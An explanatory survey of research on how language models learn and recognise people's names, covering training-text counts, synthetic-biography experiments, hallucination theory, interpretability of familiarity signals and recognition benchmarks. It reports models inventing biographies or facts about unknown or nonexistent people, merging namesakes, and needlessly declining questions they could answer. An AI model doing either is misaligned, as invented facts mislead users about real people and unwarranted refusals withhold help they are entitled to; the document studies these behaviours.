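Most developers keep their training text secret, so researchers usually have to guess how often a name appears in it. But OLMo's developers publish theirs. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models, one with about 7 billion weights and one with about 32 billion. They drew 5,000 random people from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and did the same for places, organizations, artworks and products. For each person they counted how often the name and its unambiguous variants appeared, and kept the 200 people with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most.

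They compared the counts with Wikipedia pageviews from July 2015 to December 2024 and with the models' judgments of fame. In one test, the model scored each person's popularity from 0 to 1,000. In the other, it picked the more popular of two people, and a standard formula (the Bradley–Terry model, which works rather like a chess rating) turned these choices into a ranking.

The table gives the results for people as Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

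| Compared with mentions in the training text | All 400 people | 200 least mentioned | 200 most mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pageviews | 0.820 | 0.003 | 0.557 |
| 7B model, scores | 0.729 | 0.082 | 0.480 |
| 7B model, pairs | 0.823 | 0.146 | 0.533 |
| 32B model, scores | 0.758 | 0.204 | 0.126 |
| 32B model, pairs | 0.837 | 0.137 | 0.602 |

The correlations for all 400 people are high in large part because they leave out the 4,600 people in the middle. Suppose that everyone in the most-mentioned group had more pageviews than everyone in the least-mentioned group, but that mentions and pageviews were unrelated within each group. The average ranks of the two groups would be 100.5 and 300.5, each 100 away from the overall average. The square of that distance, 10,000, is three quarters of the total variance of the ranks (about 400² / 12, or 13,333), so the overall correlation would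 still be 0.75.

For two completely separate groups of equal size, the general rule is

> overall correlation ≈ 0.75 + (correlation in the lower group + correlation in the upper group) / 8

For pageviews, the rule gives 0.75 + (0.003 + 0.557) / 8 = 0.82, the same as the reported correlation. For the 32B model's paired judgments, it gives 0.84, against a reported 0.837. So the headline correlations are high mostly because pageviews and models both separate well-known people from obscure ones. A sample that included moderately well-known people would probably have given lower correlations.

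The relationship is still fairly strong among the 200 most-mentioned people, but there is hardly any among the least mentioned. In a group of 200, chance alone produces a correlation beyond 0.14 in either direction about one time in twenty, so 0.137 is borderline and 0.003 is effectively zero. Mentions could still matter for obscure people, who may all have so few that the differences between them are mostly luck.

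The counts are also less reliable for obscure people, because an exact match for a name may refer to a namesake. When Gottesman and colleagues searched Wikipedia for exact names, up to 16% of the passages they retrieved were not about the intended subject. That share rose to as much as 73% when they ignored capitalization and included every known alias.

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow training mentions more closely than they follow Wikipedia pageviews. Their published correlations don't establish this, because they compare judgments with mentions, and pageviews with mentions, but never judgments with pageviews. The researchers also didn't test the models on facts about the 400 people, and a model can rank a name as famous without being able to answer questions about what that person did.

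### Experiments with invented people

In real text, the people with the most mentions also have the most varied coverage, so it is hard to tell which of the two helps. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, separated the two by inventing 100,000 people. Each had a unique three-part name, a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a place of work. The researchers trained small models from scratch on six-sentence biographies of everyone, then trained the models further on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested whether a model could answer the same kinds of questions about the other half.

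| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five different wordings, same order | 41% |
| Five different wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

The models were trained on the biographies hundreds of times and could reproduce them almost perfectly, so too little repetition doesn't explain the failure. Even a larger model that saw each person's one biography 1,350 times couldn't answer questions about people outside the half used to train it on question answering.

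To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each fact from the numbers inside the model at different points in a biography. When the training text had one fixed biography per person, the classifiers could almost never recover the employer until the word just before it. The model had apparently learned that someone born on a certain date who went to a certain university works at a certain company, so it needed the earlier sentences to recall the employer, and a question that gives only the name doesn't include them. When the training text had five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifiers could recover all six facts as soon as the model had read the name. Without this variety, the birth date was the only fact the model could often recall (33% of the time), and it came straight after the name in the fixed biography.

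If web text works the same way, a hundred copies of one press biography may teach a model less about a person than five articles by different journalists. But the failure also depends on the order of training. When the researchers mixed the questions and answers in with the biographies from the start, a single biography per person was enough for 86.6% accuracy.

They then added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five shuffled rewordings, and left the other people with one biography each. The further training used only questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on everyone else rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies hadn't changed. In a more natural set of biographies written by another language model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. The model seems to have learned from the varied celebrity biographies to store facts under a person's name, and it then did so for everyone. Adding ordinary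 text from Wikipedia and books instead of the celebrity biographies didn't have this effect, so the celebrity biographies had to resemble the others.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used similar biographies to follow the process over time. At first their models learned only what was typical, such as which cities are common birthplaces. Performance then plateaued at the best level possible without knowledge of individuals. The models began to attach particular facts to particular people only after this plateau. Its length was almost proportional to the number of people in the data, which makes sense if a model needs several exposures to the same person before it can link a birthplace to a name.

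Making some people more frequent than others shortened the plateau. The researchers gave the i-th person a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, so everyone appears equally often when α is 0, and the inequality grows with α. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the first person appears about 25 times as often as the hundredth.

But inequality also slows the last phase, because a model can't learn the facts about a rare person until it has seen them often enough. Mentions of celebrities help a model learn how to look people up, but they take up training text that could have covered rarer people. The best results came from training on a small group of people first and then on everyone equally.

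Adding people after training was much harder. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a finished model on new individuals, it lost much of the information it had stored about the original ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies only partly prevented this. The models were tiny and no two people in the data shared a name, so the percentages won't carry over to a commercial chatbot, but the need for variety and the tension between celebrities and everyone else may well apply there too.

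### What facts seen once imply about errors

Some mistakes would remain even if a model retained all of its training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* for base models, which have been trained to imitate text but not yet trained further to become assistants. Kalai and Vempala made a simpler version of the argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

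Suppose training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Einstein's appears many times, but 20 million of the statements concern people whose birthday is stated only once, perhaps in an obituary. The fraction of statements seen once, which the paper calls the singleton rate, is then 20%. A statistical rule due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good uses this fraction to estimate the chance that the next statement will be about someone new. Similarly, if a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the log, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is roughly 20%.

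So about a fifth of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. Nothing in a name reveals a birthday, and a guess is right about once in 365 times. A base model that imitates text in which a date comes next will write a date, and it will nearly always be wrong. With N statements and at least E wrong answers to each question, the theorem says that, at least 99% of the time,

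> error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With E = 364 and N = 100 million, this is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% minus δ. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the probability the model gives to the answers it rates as likely and the probability those answers have in real text. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training pushes δ close to zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

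The unavoidable errors are about people who never appeared in the training text, and the singletons only indicate how many such people there are. In principle, a model could remember all of the 20 million birthdays it saw once. But real models forget or fail to store much of what they see, as the experiments with invented people suggest, so their error rates should be above the floor.

The error rate in the theorem also weights people by how often they appear in the text, so someone who asks mainly about private individuals should expect more errors than the formula implies. However, the argument applies only to arbitrary facts. A model can often guess nationality from a name, and Kalai and Vempala point out that the titles of published articles tend to appear many times, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them.

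In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the idea by training T5 and GPT-2 models on invented biographies and varying how many of the biographies appeared only once. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that the models made more false statements when more facts appeared only once, as the theory predicts.

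An assistant could in principle avoid errors by answering only what it knows, because the theorem doesn't count "I don't know" as an error. But when DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times in May 2025 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know" when unsure. Developers have therefore had little incentive to train models to abstain, but this doesn't explain how a model could tell which people it knows.

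### How a network puts a name together

A model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises the list in a series of layers. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network processes each token's list separately.

Zucchet and colleagues combine earlier work by several groups to describe how this produces a fact about a person. Attention in the first layer gathers the pieces of the name at its last token, so that "Obama" carries the information that "Barack" came before it. The feed-forward networks then work rather like a lookup table, matching the combined name and adding what the model has stored about that person. When the text reaches a phrase like "was born in", attention in a late layer picks out the birthplace and brings it to the point where the model predicts the next word. The model has more pieces to combine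 when it splits a rare first name into several tokens.

The plateau in their experiments seems to be the time a model needs to build this machinery. The plateau disappeared when they restarted training with the attention patterns of a model that had already passed it.

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for the point at which a model recognises a person by searching for single neurons, the units of a feed-forward network, that respond to one person, place or thing. They used 200 well-known subjects, 48 of them people. For each subject, they gave the model phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and picked the neuron that was most strongly and consistently active at the end of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model from Alibaba, 99% of these neurons were in the first six of its 28 layers.

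To check whether the neurons mattered, the researchers reversed their output. Reversing the Obama neuron's output cut a measure of the model's recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. The neurons for 131 of the 200 subjects passed a test of this kind, but only 26 of those subjects were people, out of 48 tested. The neurons for George Washington, Mark Twain and Muhammad Ali did not pass.

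They also tried the reverse, asking questions like "Who is the spouse of X?" and switching on a person's neuron at the X. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the real name. The correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens 63.3% of the time with the right neuron on, compared with 1.8% with another subject's neuron on. The researchers chose the best activation strength for each subject separately, which may have inflated the first figure.

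Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" activated the same neuron, and Yona and colleagues take this as a sign that it represents the man instead of a string of letters. But in their full list, Helen of Troy has the same neuron as the city of Troy, and the football club Atlético de Madrid has the same one as Madrid, so some neurons may respond mainly to the last word. The list also counts plain "David", "Jacob", "Paul" and "Peter" as people. Neurons for all four passed the test, but they could represent the name as much as any one person. The results were also weaker in the other models, and since the subjects were all well known, they show little about how a model stores someone with only a handful of mentions.

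### Familiar names and invented lives

In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, as soon as the models started to learn facts about the people in their training data, they also gave overconfident wrong answers about people who weren't in it. The models were still less confident about these people than about those they had seen, so there was some internal difference between known and unknown names.

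In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues found signals of this kind with sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers down into simpler patterns. Some patterns were active when the model could recall facts about an athlete or a film, and others when it couldn't. Strengthening the signal for an unknown name made a chat model refuse questions about somebody it knew, and strengthening the signal for a known name made it invent facts about somebody it didn't. The researchers had found the patterns in the base model, before any training as an assistant, so the later training seems to have connected an existing familiarity signal to refusal.

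Anthropic's researchers found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Claude declines to answer by default and answers only when something inhibits this reluctance, as a familiar name does. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a test with a made-up person, Michael Batkin. Claude declined to answer a question about him until the researchers artificially activated the signals for a known name, and then it began to make things up.

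The same thing can happen without interference. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* explains that the mechanism can misfire when the model recognises a name but has little specific knowledge about its bearer. The familiar name switches off the refusal, so the model answers even though the lookup finds nothing definite. It then writes a plausible biography that describes no real person, probably using details typical of people with that kind of name or in that kind of setting, since a model learns typical facts first.

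This may put people with moderate coverage at more risk than complete unknowns. Any mention could make a name more familiar to a model, but a fact has to appear alongside the name. Somebody who appears in many lists of speakers or committee members could therefore become familiar even if the training text contains almost no facts about them. The same could happen to an unknown person who shares a name with several minor public figures. Both cases follow from the mechanism, but the experiments on it used artificial signals or clear examples of known and unknown names, so they don't show how often this happens to real people.

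Recent models often decline to answer, especially about people. In September and October 2026, Giordano and Razniewski gave three models 100 Wikipedia subjects from each of ten categories and asked for every fact they knew, or an empty list if they didn't know the subject. All three did worst on people. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people and for at most 16 subjects in any other category. When it answered about people, the reference texts supported 81.6% of its statements, but its answers covered only 13.5% of the facts in those texts.

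Giordano and Razniewski suspect that GPT-5.4 holds back knowledge about people, possibly because of its safety training. Alternatively, a random person with a Wikipedia article may be more obscure than a random event or animal. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The models often invented facts when they should have returned an empty list. Given the names of 100 things that don't exist, such as the Valdora Strait, GPT-5.4 invented facts for 22, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. Many of the names contained familiar parts, like "iPhone 19 Pro" and "International Airport of Andorra", which may have made them harder to reject. Most were names of places, products and institutions, so the rates for invented people could be different.

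A model's threshold for abstaining can also change without any change in its weights. On 500 random Wikipedia subjects of all kinds, Claude Opus 4.6 returned 90 empty lists at low reasoning effort and 15 at high. With more effort, its coverage of the reference facts rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, while the share of its statements that were supported fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. At low effort, the model declined to answer about subjects it knew something about.

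## Which people models recognise by name

The easy way to measure recognition is to ask several models who someone is and how sure they are. A stricter test is whether the models can state something true about the person that they couldn't have guessed.

### In the Weights

Joey Flynn and Thomas Dimson, former OpenAI employees, built the website In the Weights, which appeared in June 2026. A visitor types in a name, and the site prompts 13 models to list up to ten people it might refer to, each with a short description and a confidence level. beSpacific's *Are You In the Weights* lists the models, which range from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to Llama 3.2 1B, which fits in about a gigabyte. The site groups similar descriptions together and gives each resulting person a strength score, which is the average of how strongly the models recognised the person, plus a bonus for the number of models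 that did. The Decoder's *Website "In the Weights" shows whether AI models know who you are* reports a top score of 996, for names such as Mozart and Taylor Swift, and scores of 175 and 262 for two of the outlet's own journalists.

An independent analysis, *Who's in the weights?*, ran 291 people through the site, chosen to range from household names to the very obscure, and compared the confidence levels of the 13 models. The most confident model averaged about 90 out of 100 and the least confident about 18. Some models reported high confidence about one Georgian judoka, while several did not recognise the name. The models agreed more on how the people ranked by fame. The rank correlation between a typical pair of models was about 0.65 (1 would be the same order), although the smallest model's ranking barely matched the others. Average confidence was nearly the same for six of seven occupational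 groups and lower for athletes. These averages apply only to the 291 people in the sample.

An average confidence of 90 doesn't mean that a model knew 90% of the people. The site's published method doesn't include checking the descriptions against a reliable source. Agreement between models gives some protection against invented biographies, which seldom match, but the scores also depend on what the visitor types. A pseudonymous writer who commented on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, scored 698, 401 or 371 when different spellings of the pseudonym were followed by the word "substack", but the pseudonym alone produced only invented people. The extra word may have helped the models find the right person or given them something to repeat.

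### Counting only facts that a model couldn't guess

Li and Shi's *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (July 2026) introduces NameRank, a measure that gives no credit for repetition or confidence. Li and Shi asked 36 models, 20 Western and 16 Chinese, about 4,685 people, tools, papers and other things. Each prompt gave a name and a short description, such as a professor's university and field, to distinguish namesakes. The model had to write about 150 words or answer "unknown".

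Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, then judged each answer against a reference text. An answer counted as recognition only if it included a specific fact that was true of this person, hard to guess and absent from the prompt. If the prompt says a mathematician works on differential equations at MIT, for example, "studies differential equations" would not count, but the title of one of her papers would. The judge could use its own knowledge to reject any claim, but it could credit only facts it could confirm.

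The score for a person e is the fraction of the models that recognised them:

> NameRank(e) = (1/36) × (sum of rec(m, e) over the 36 models m)

Here rec(m, e) is 1 if model m's answer passed the test and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0.12 means that about four of the 36 models recognised the person.

To see how much credit guessing could earn, Li and Shi also asked about people and things they had made up. The 41 invented people and artifacts averaged 0.01. Four invented papers averaged 0.06, because a descriptive title makes it easy to guess what a paper is about. When models answered about real names instead of refusing, about a third of their roughly 128,000 answers earned no credit under the rule.

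Differences between the people and things explained 56% of the variance in the verdicts, and differences between models explained 9%. That 9% means the models' recognition rates had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. About half of all verdicts were positive, so the total variance was about 0.25, and the square root of 9% of that is 0.15. Most of the remaining variance must come from which particular people each model happened to recognise, and from chance. Newer models also did better on nearly every group. For computer science faculty, the rate rose by about 0.30 for each year later that a model's training cutoff fell, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same set of models.

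### Who scored high and who scored low

| Group | Average NameRank |
|---|---|
| People listed as authors of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card | 0.09 |
| Authors of the DeepSeek-V3 technical report | 0.10 |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 0.12 |
| Putnam Fellows (a North American university maths contest) | 0.34 |
| Working researchers with 500 to 30,000 citations | 0.40 |
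| Authors of papers that won best-paper awards | 0.53 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.55 |
| Originators of named methods in AI | 0.65 |
| Winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics, 2000 to 2023 | 0.98 |

A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests. Hundreds of millions of people have used ChatGPT, but only about three of the 36 models could give any specific information about a typical person on the GPT-5 list.

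Small differences in the table aren't reliable. When Li and Shi drew smaller samples to compare with prizewinners, the researchers scored 0.46 instead of 0.40 and the olympiad medallists 0.19 instead of 0.12. The best-paper authors scored only 0.07 higher than the smaller sample of researchers.

The scores also depend on the judge. On a sample of the same answers, GPT-5.1 credited 18% of those about researchers and 3% of those about the olympiad medallists, while the usual judge credited 42% and 12%. Li and Shi describe this as a fairly uniform shift that doesn't change their findings. The groups did stay in the same order, but the gap between researchers and medallists fell from 30 percentage points to 15.

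### What citations explain

Bojie Li, who co-wrote NameRank, had already found that citations are a poor guide to whom models recognise. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), released in April, set out to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models from how many obscure facts they could state. Its test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Li tried the questions on six models of increasing size and placed each one in the tier of the smallest model that could answer it. Questions that none of the six got right went into the hardest tier.

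In 345 of the questions, the model had to name a computer scientist's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with them. Naming only the correct subfield earned half a point. The average recognition rate was 7% for researchers with fewer than 100 citations and 59% for those with at least 10,000. Citations and the h-index (the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each) together explained about 35% of the variance in recognition. Recognition was nearly always low for researchers with few citations, but it varied among those with many. In NameRank, citations alone explained about 22% of the variance. A lower figure is expected there because the sample included only researchers with between 500 and 30,000 citations.

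Errors in the data probably made citations look less important than they are. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) found that 86 of the 345 researchers shared a name with another researcher who had at least 50 citations. Some citation totals belonged to a namesake in chemistry or medicine, which made obscure computer scientists look like famous ones the models didn't recognise. Li later removed 59 of the ambiguous researcher questions from the estimates of model size, but the published citation analysis still covers all 345.

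Sturb and LawrenceC also found a scoring flaw, and correcting both problems cut the size estimates for the best closed models from about 10 trillion weights to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days without any review. A coding agent also ran NameRank's experiments and wrote its text under the authors' direction, and nobody has published a comparable check of that work.

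### Names and dates

Another 557 questions in Li's test were about institutions, places and works. Li compared how often models could give a thing's name with how often they could give the year it was founded or opened. Li measured each thing's fame by the number of Wikipedia language editions that had an article about it.

| Wikipedia editions | Questions | Name correct | Year correct |
|---|---|---|---|
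| 1 to 5 | 126 | 29.9% | 25.9% |
| 6 to 15 | 127 | 61.4% | 53.3% |
| 16 or more | 39 | 72.8% | 47.3% |

The gap was 4 percentage points for obscure things and more than 25 for famous ones. We would expect such a gap from the results of Gottesman and colleagues, because every article about a famous bridge repeats its name but few give the year it opened. Models also rarely abstained on dates. They answered 37% to 47% of questions about years incorrectly, compared with fewer than 1% of those about capitals, probably because any four-digit number makes a plausible year.

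Only 39 questions were about the most famous things, and none of these results are about people. If the same pattern holds for people, a model that recognises a politician's name may still get her year of birth wrong.

### Do named works make people known?

Li and Shi explain their results by suggesting that models recognise people through named works, such as a method, a tool or a company, and that titles and medals do little by themselves. Unlike a medal, a popular piece of software adds a new name to what people write, and its manuals and tutorials may mention the person who wrote it.

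Their most direct evidence comes from ten pairs of makers and works, and in seven of them the work scored higher. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, scored 0.94, and its creator Harrison Chase scored 0.75. Perplexity scored 0.89, and its co-founder Aravind Srinivas scored 0.75. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was an exception, scoring 0.86, while nanoGPT, one of his many projects, scored 0.78.

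But a tool can be well known without making its creator well known. Jiayi Weng, an engineer at OpenAI, scored 0.22, while Tianshou, the software library Weng created, scored 0.78. Six colleagues without a widely known tool averaged 0.16, and two of them scored higher than Weng. Researchers who wrote foundational AI papers also fit the theory poorly. Each had a famous work, but they scored 0.45, no better than the 0.46 of ordinary researchers in the same comparison. Perhaps most articles about those papers leave out most of their authors. If so, recognition depends on how often text connects a person's name with specific facts, and a named work helps only when it leads to such text.

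Li and Shi also tested whether naming the work in the prompt would help models recognise its maker. Across 11 pairs, the average change was −0.01, with four scores rising, five falling and two staying the same. They conclude that a prompt can't create recognition. However, the scoring rule makes it hard for scores to rise, because a fact stated in the prompt no longer earns credit. A model that knew only that Weng made Tianshou would pass without the hint and fail with it.

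The contrast between medallists and researchers has other possible causes. Li and Shi chose researchers who had been cited at least 500 times, which guarantees a body of text about their work. The medallists won a contest as teenagers, and many had careers outside the English-speaking world. The prompts also described researchers by their job and field, but medallists only by their award and its year. A model might identify someone as a professor without connecting her to a medal she won at 17. Finally, the judge followed a stricter rule for medallists. It could credit only facts in the reference text or major, well-documented achievements, because Li and Shi didn't trust its memory of obscure medallists.

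In a separate test, Li and Shi looked up all 103 medallists from China's 2009 informatics olympiad and wrote a reference text about each one's later career. The gold medallists still averaged only 0.10, the silver medallists 0.03 and the bronze medallists 0.02, so thin reference texts don't explain the low scores. The best-recognised person, a gold medallist who is now a computer vision professor at Stanford, scored 0.39. The ten gold medallists with the lowest contest scores averaged 0.078 for recognition and the ten silver medallists with the highest contest scores averaged 0.053, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results support the claim that the medal itself adds little to recognition, though groups of ten are too small to rule out a small effect.

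Having a Wikipedia article also explained little of the variance in researchers' scores (about 10%), and 92% of researchers had no article. Pageviews correlated strongly with recognition for actors (0.83) and athletes (0.86) but hardly at all for researchers (0.05). The figure for researchers is imprecise because it comes from the 8% who had articles, probably about 50 people.

How people publish may also matter. In *Why So Lucky In Weights?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reports scoring 956 on In the Weights, above the Nobel-winning economists Kenneth Arrow (905) and Paul Milgrom (892). Hanson guesses that models have learned so much about him because his writing is free, short and much discussed online, and because training gives less weight to prestige than human readers do. A commenter added that many of the lower-scoring scholars published in old journals that may never have been digitised.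 James Buchanan, another Nobel-winning economist, scored only 454, but sharing a name with an American president probably lowered his score.

Hanson's explanation is compatible with Li and Shi's, since both say that people become known through text that ties their names to something distinctive. To test the two explanations separately, researchers would need to count how often each person's name appears in a model's training text and check whether people with named works are better known than others with the same count. Mozafari and colleagues have shown that such counts are possible for the OLMo models. Li and Shi didn't count mentions, and they inferred how many named works went with each award from the type of award.

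### Institutions, countries and gender

Computer science professors scored an average of 0.79 at MIT, 0.78 at Stanford, 0.76 at Berkeley and 0.62 at the University of Michigan. Li and Shi attribute the differences to the amount of English-language text that surrounds a university, such as newsletters, podcasts and tutorials. To rule out differences in research output, they compared researchers with between 500 and 30,000 citations, and those at MIT and Berkeley still scored higher than those at UC San Diego and UC Irvine. But the upper end of that range is 60 times the lower end, so the MIT researchers could still have been cited much more.

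Faculty in the United States scored 0.64, compared with 0.33 in China and 0.26 in India. The American figure comes from 206 people, the Chinese one from eight and the Indian one from fewer than eight. The American and Chinese confidence intervals don't overlap, so a gap between those two groups is likely. Names may explain part of it, since Li found that researchers with common East Asian names were recognised about half as often as others with similar citation counts. The language of the prompt had little effect on the scores, as no group's average changed by more than 0.04 when Li and Shi repeated 240 of their questions in Chinese.

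Among computer science faculty, 252 people with men's first names scored 0.085 higher than 77 with women's first names (p = 0.004). In two smaller groups of researchers, the gaps were 0.025 and 0.055, and neither was statistically significant. Li and Shi guessed gender from first names using a program that couldn't classify most East Asian names, so the result applies mainly to people with Western names.

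Li and Shi treat the gap between male and female professors as a bias that the models inherited from their training text. But men also led by 0.21 among actors and 0.27 among athletes, and Li and Shi attribute those gaps to the men in the sample being more famous. The male professors could also have been more famous. The comparison doesn't adjust for seniority or citations, so it can't show whether models recognise a woman less often than a man with the same career.

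### Attention to news events

Wikipedia records how many people read about a news event each day, whereas nobody has a complete record of the attention a person has received over a lifetime. Li and Shi used these daily counts for 258 events from 2021 to 2023, such as elections, storms and trials, to test the effect of attention. The average score rose from 0.61 for the tenth of events with the fewest views in their first year to 0.95 for the tenth with the most.

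Li and Shi then split each event's total views into a peak, the views on its busiest day, and a duration, the total divided by the peak. A one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of the peak was associated with a rise of 0.127 in the score, and the corresponding rise for duration was 0.043. They conclude that the peak of attention to a story mattered more than how long the story lasted, because writers produce most of the lasting text about a story at its height.

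The numbers support a weaker conclusion. By definition,

> log(total views) = log(peak) + log(duration)

Total views alone explained 38.7% of the variance in scores, and so did peak and duration entered as two separate variables. If a peak ten times higher raised recognition more than a duration ten times longer, separating the two should have improved the fit. More likely, both count about equally, and peak explains more of the differences because it varied much more between events.

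These are also events rather than people. A storm gets most of its coverage within weeks, while a scientist may get a little every year for decades. The nearest evidence about people, from Wang and Song, suggests that lasting attention matters, but it concerns how often a model used what it remembered rather than how much it knew.

### Asking a model whom it knows

Asking models whom they know would take much less work than checking their answers. Li and Shi tried this with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They showed each model 3,350 pairs of names with short descriptions and asked which of the two it knew more specific facts about. The model could also answer that it knew both equally well or knew neither. Li and Shi turned each model's choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula, which Mozafari and colleagues had used for judgments of fame.

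The three rankings combined correlated at 0.83 with NameRank, so they are a fair guide to who is widely known. They were a much worse guide to what each model knew. The three models' rankings correlated with one another at about 0.90, but each correlated with NameRank at only 0.53 to 0.61. Because three companies trained the models separately, such close agreement suggests that the models ranked names by how famous they seemed rather than by what the models could say about them.

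In the most informative pairs, a model had shown that it knew the less famous name but not the more famous one. GPT-5.5 chose the name it knew in 65% of these pairs, while the other two models did so in only 36%. Most of the other answers were "neither", which was wrong because the model had already stated facts about one of the names. The percentages are rough because only 109 pairs across the three models were of this kind.

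Li and Shi also report that the rankings had almost no correlation with how much information each model could give about the names it recognised. This evidence is weaker than it seems because it relies on a score for how much of the reference text an answer covered, and they acknowledge elsewhere that such scores can't be compared between people.

The models almost never claimed to recognise a person who didn't exist. When an invented name was paired with one the model recognised, the model chose the invented name in only 1 of 684 pairs. Having a real name to choose instead probably helped, since models were fooled far more often when Giordano and Razniewski asked about nonexistent things one at a time.

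A model's statement that it doesn't know someone is less reliable. In Li's earlier test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions in the fifth tier, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 85%. The overall score fell from 72.6% to 51.1%. Li thinks most of the drop came from greater reluctance to answer rather than lost knowledge, though the test can't prove it. NameRank counts every "unknown" as a failure, so it may underestimate how well the weights represent some people with low scores.

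## What happens when many people share a name

Training text uses the same few tokens to name everyone called Wei Zhang, so a model asked about one of them may answer with a fact about another. The birthplace or employer that follows the name depends on which person the writer meant, and a model can predict the right one only from the surrounding words.

Models can separate identical names when the context differs enough. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) measured how well a model's internal numbers distinguish different things with the same name, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For Llama 2 7B, the score rose from 0.38 at the input to 0.87 by layer 8. Mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at the input but clearly separated by layer 8. However, both Georgias are very well known, and a person with three mentions gives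 a model much less information.

### What a clause of context can do

A simple calculation shows why a job, city or employer can matter so much. It extends the formula for the share of mentions by multiplying each person's mentions, m_i, by c_i, the fraction of them that fit the clause a user has added:

> P(person i | name and clause) = m_i × c_i / (sum of m_j × c_j over all bearers j)

Suppose a text collection mentions a footballer 900 times and a historian with the same name 100 times. Given only the name, there is a 90% probability that it refers to the footballer. If the user adds "who teaches in Leeds", and this fits half of the historian's mentions but only one in a thousand of the footballer's, that leaves 50 matching mentions of the historian and an expected 0.9 of the footballer. The historian's probability rises from 10% to about 98%. Training rewards predictions that come close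 to this result, though models don't carry out the calculation explicitly.

A clause that fits both people equally well cancels out of the formula. If a dentist has the same name but no mentions, m is zero for the dentist, and no clause can raise it. A clause can rule out the footballer, but the model still has no facts about the dentist to draw on.

Li and Shi put a clause of this kind in every prompt but didn't report results for the same people without it, so their scores don't measure how much it helps. Such a clause can't replace missing knowledge, since few models recognised the people who wrote the GPT-5 system card even when the prompt included one.

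### The wrong person, a mixture or no answer

If the context is too weak, a model may describe the namesake with the most mentions, as GPT-5.6 Luna did when it gave a gardener named Sheryl Crow the famous singer's occupation. Such errors are hard to notice because the answer is true of the famous person.

A model may also merge people who share a name into one person. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) collected 500 names, with an average of 4.6 bearers each, from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list articles with the same title. For each name, they gave five models the five most relevant 100-word passages from Wikipedia and asked for a biography based only on those passages. Llama 2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football coach, although the passages came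 with titles that distinguished the two men.

The usual way to score such a biography is to split it into single facts and count how many of them Wikipedia supports. The Hanley biography scores 100%, because each fact is true of some Dick Hanley. Chiang and Lee therefore changed the rule. If a paragraph reads as a description of one person, its score is

> facts supported by the best-matching person's article / all facts in the paragraph

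One biography of the explorer John Hemming mixed in the schooling of a second John Hemming and the physics degree of a third. The new rule lowered its score from 100% to 71%. On average, the rule lowered the scores of Llama and another open model, Tulu, by 8% to 16%. The ChatGPT model of early 2023 did much better. Some outputs avoided the problem by describing the namesakes separately, such as a president of the Mormon church and a Pennsylvania congressman, both named Joseph F. Smith.

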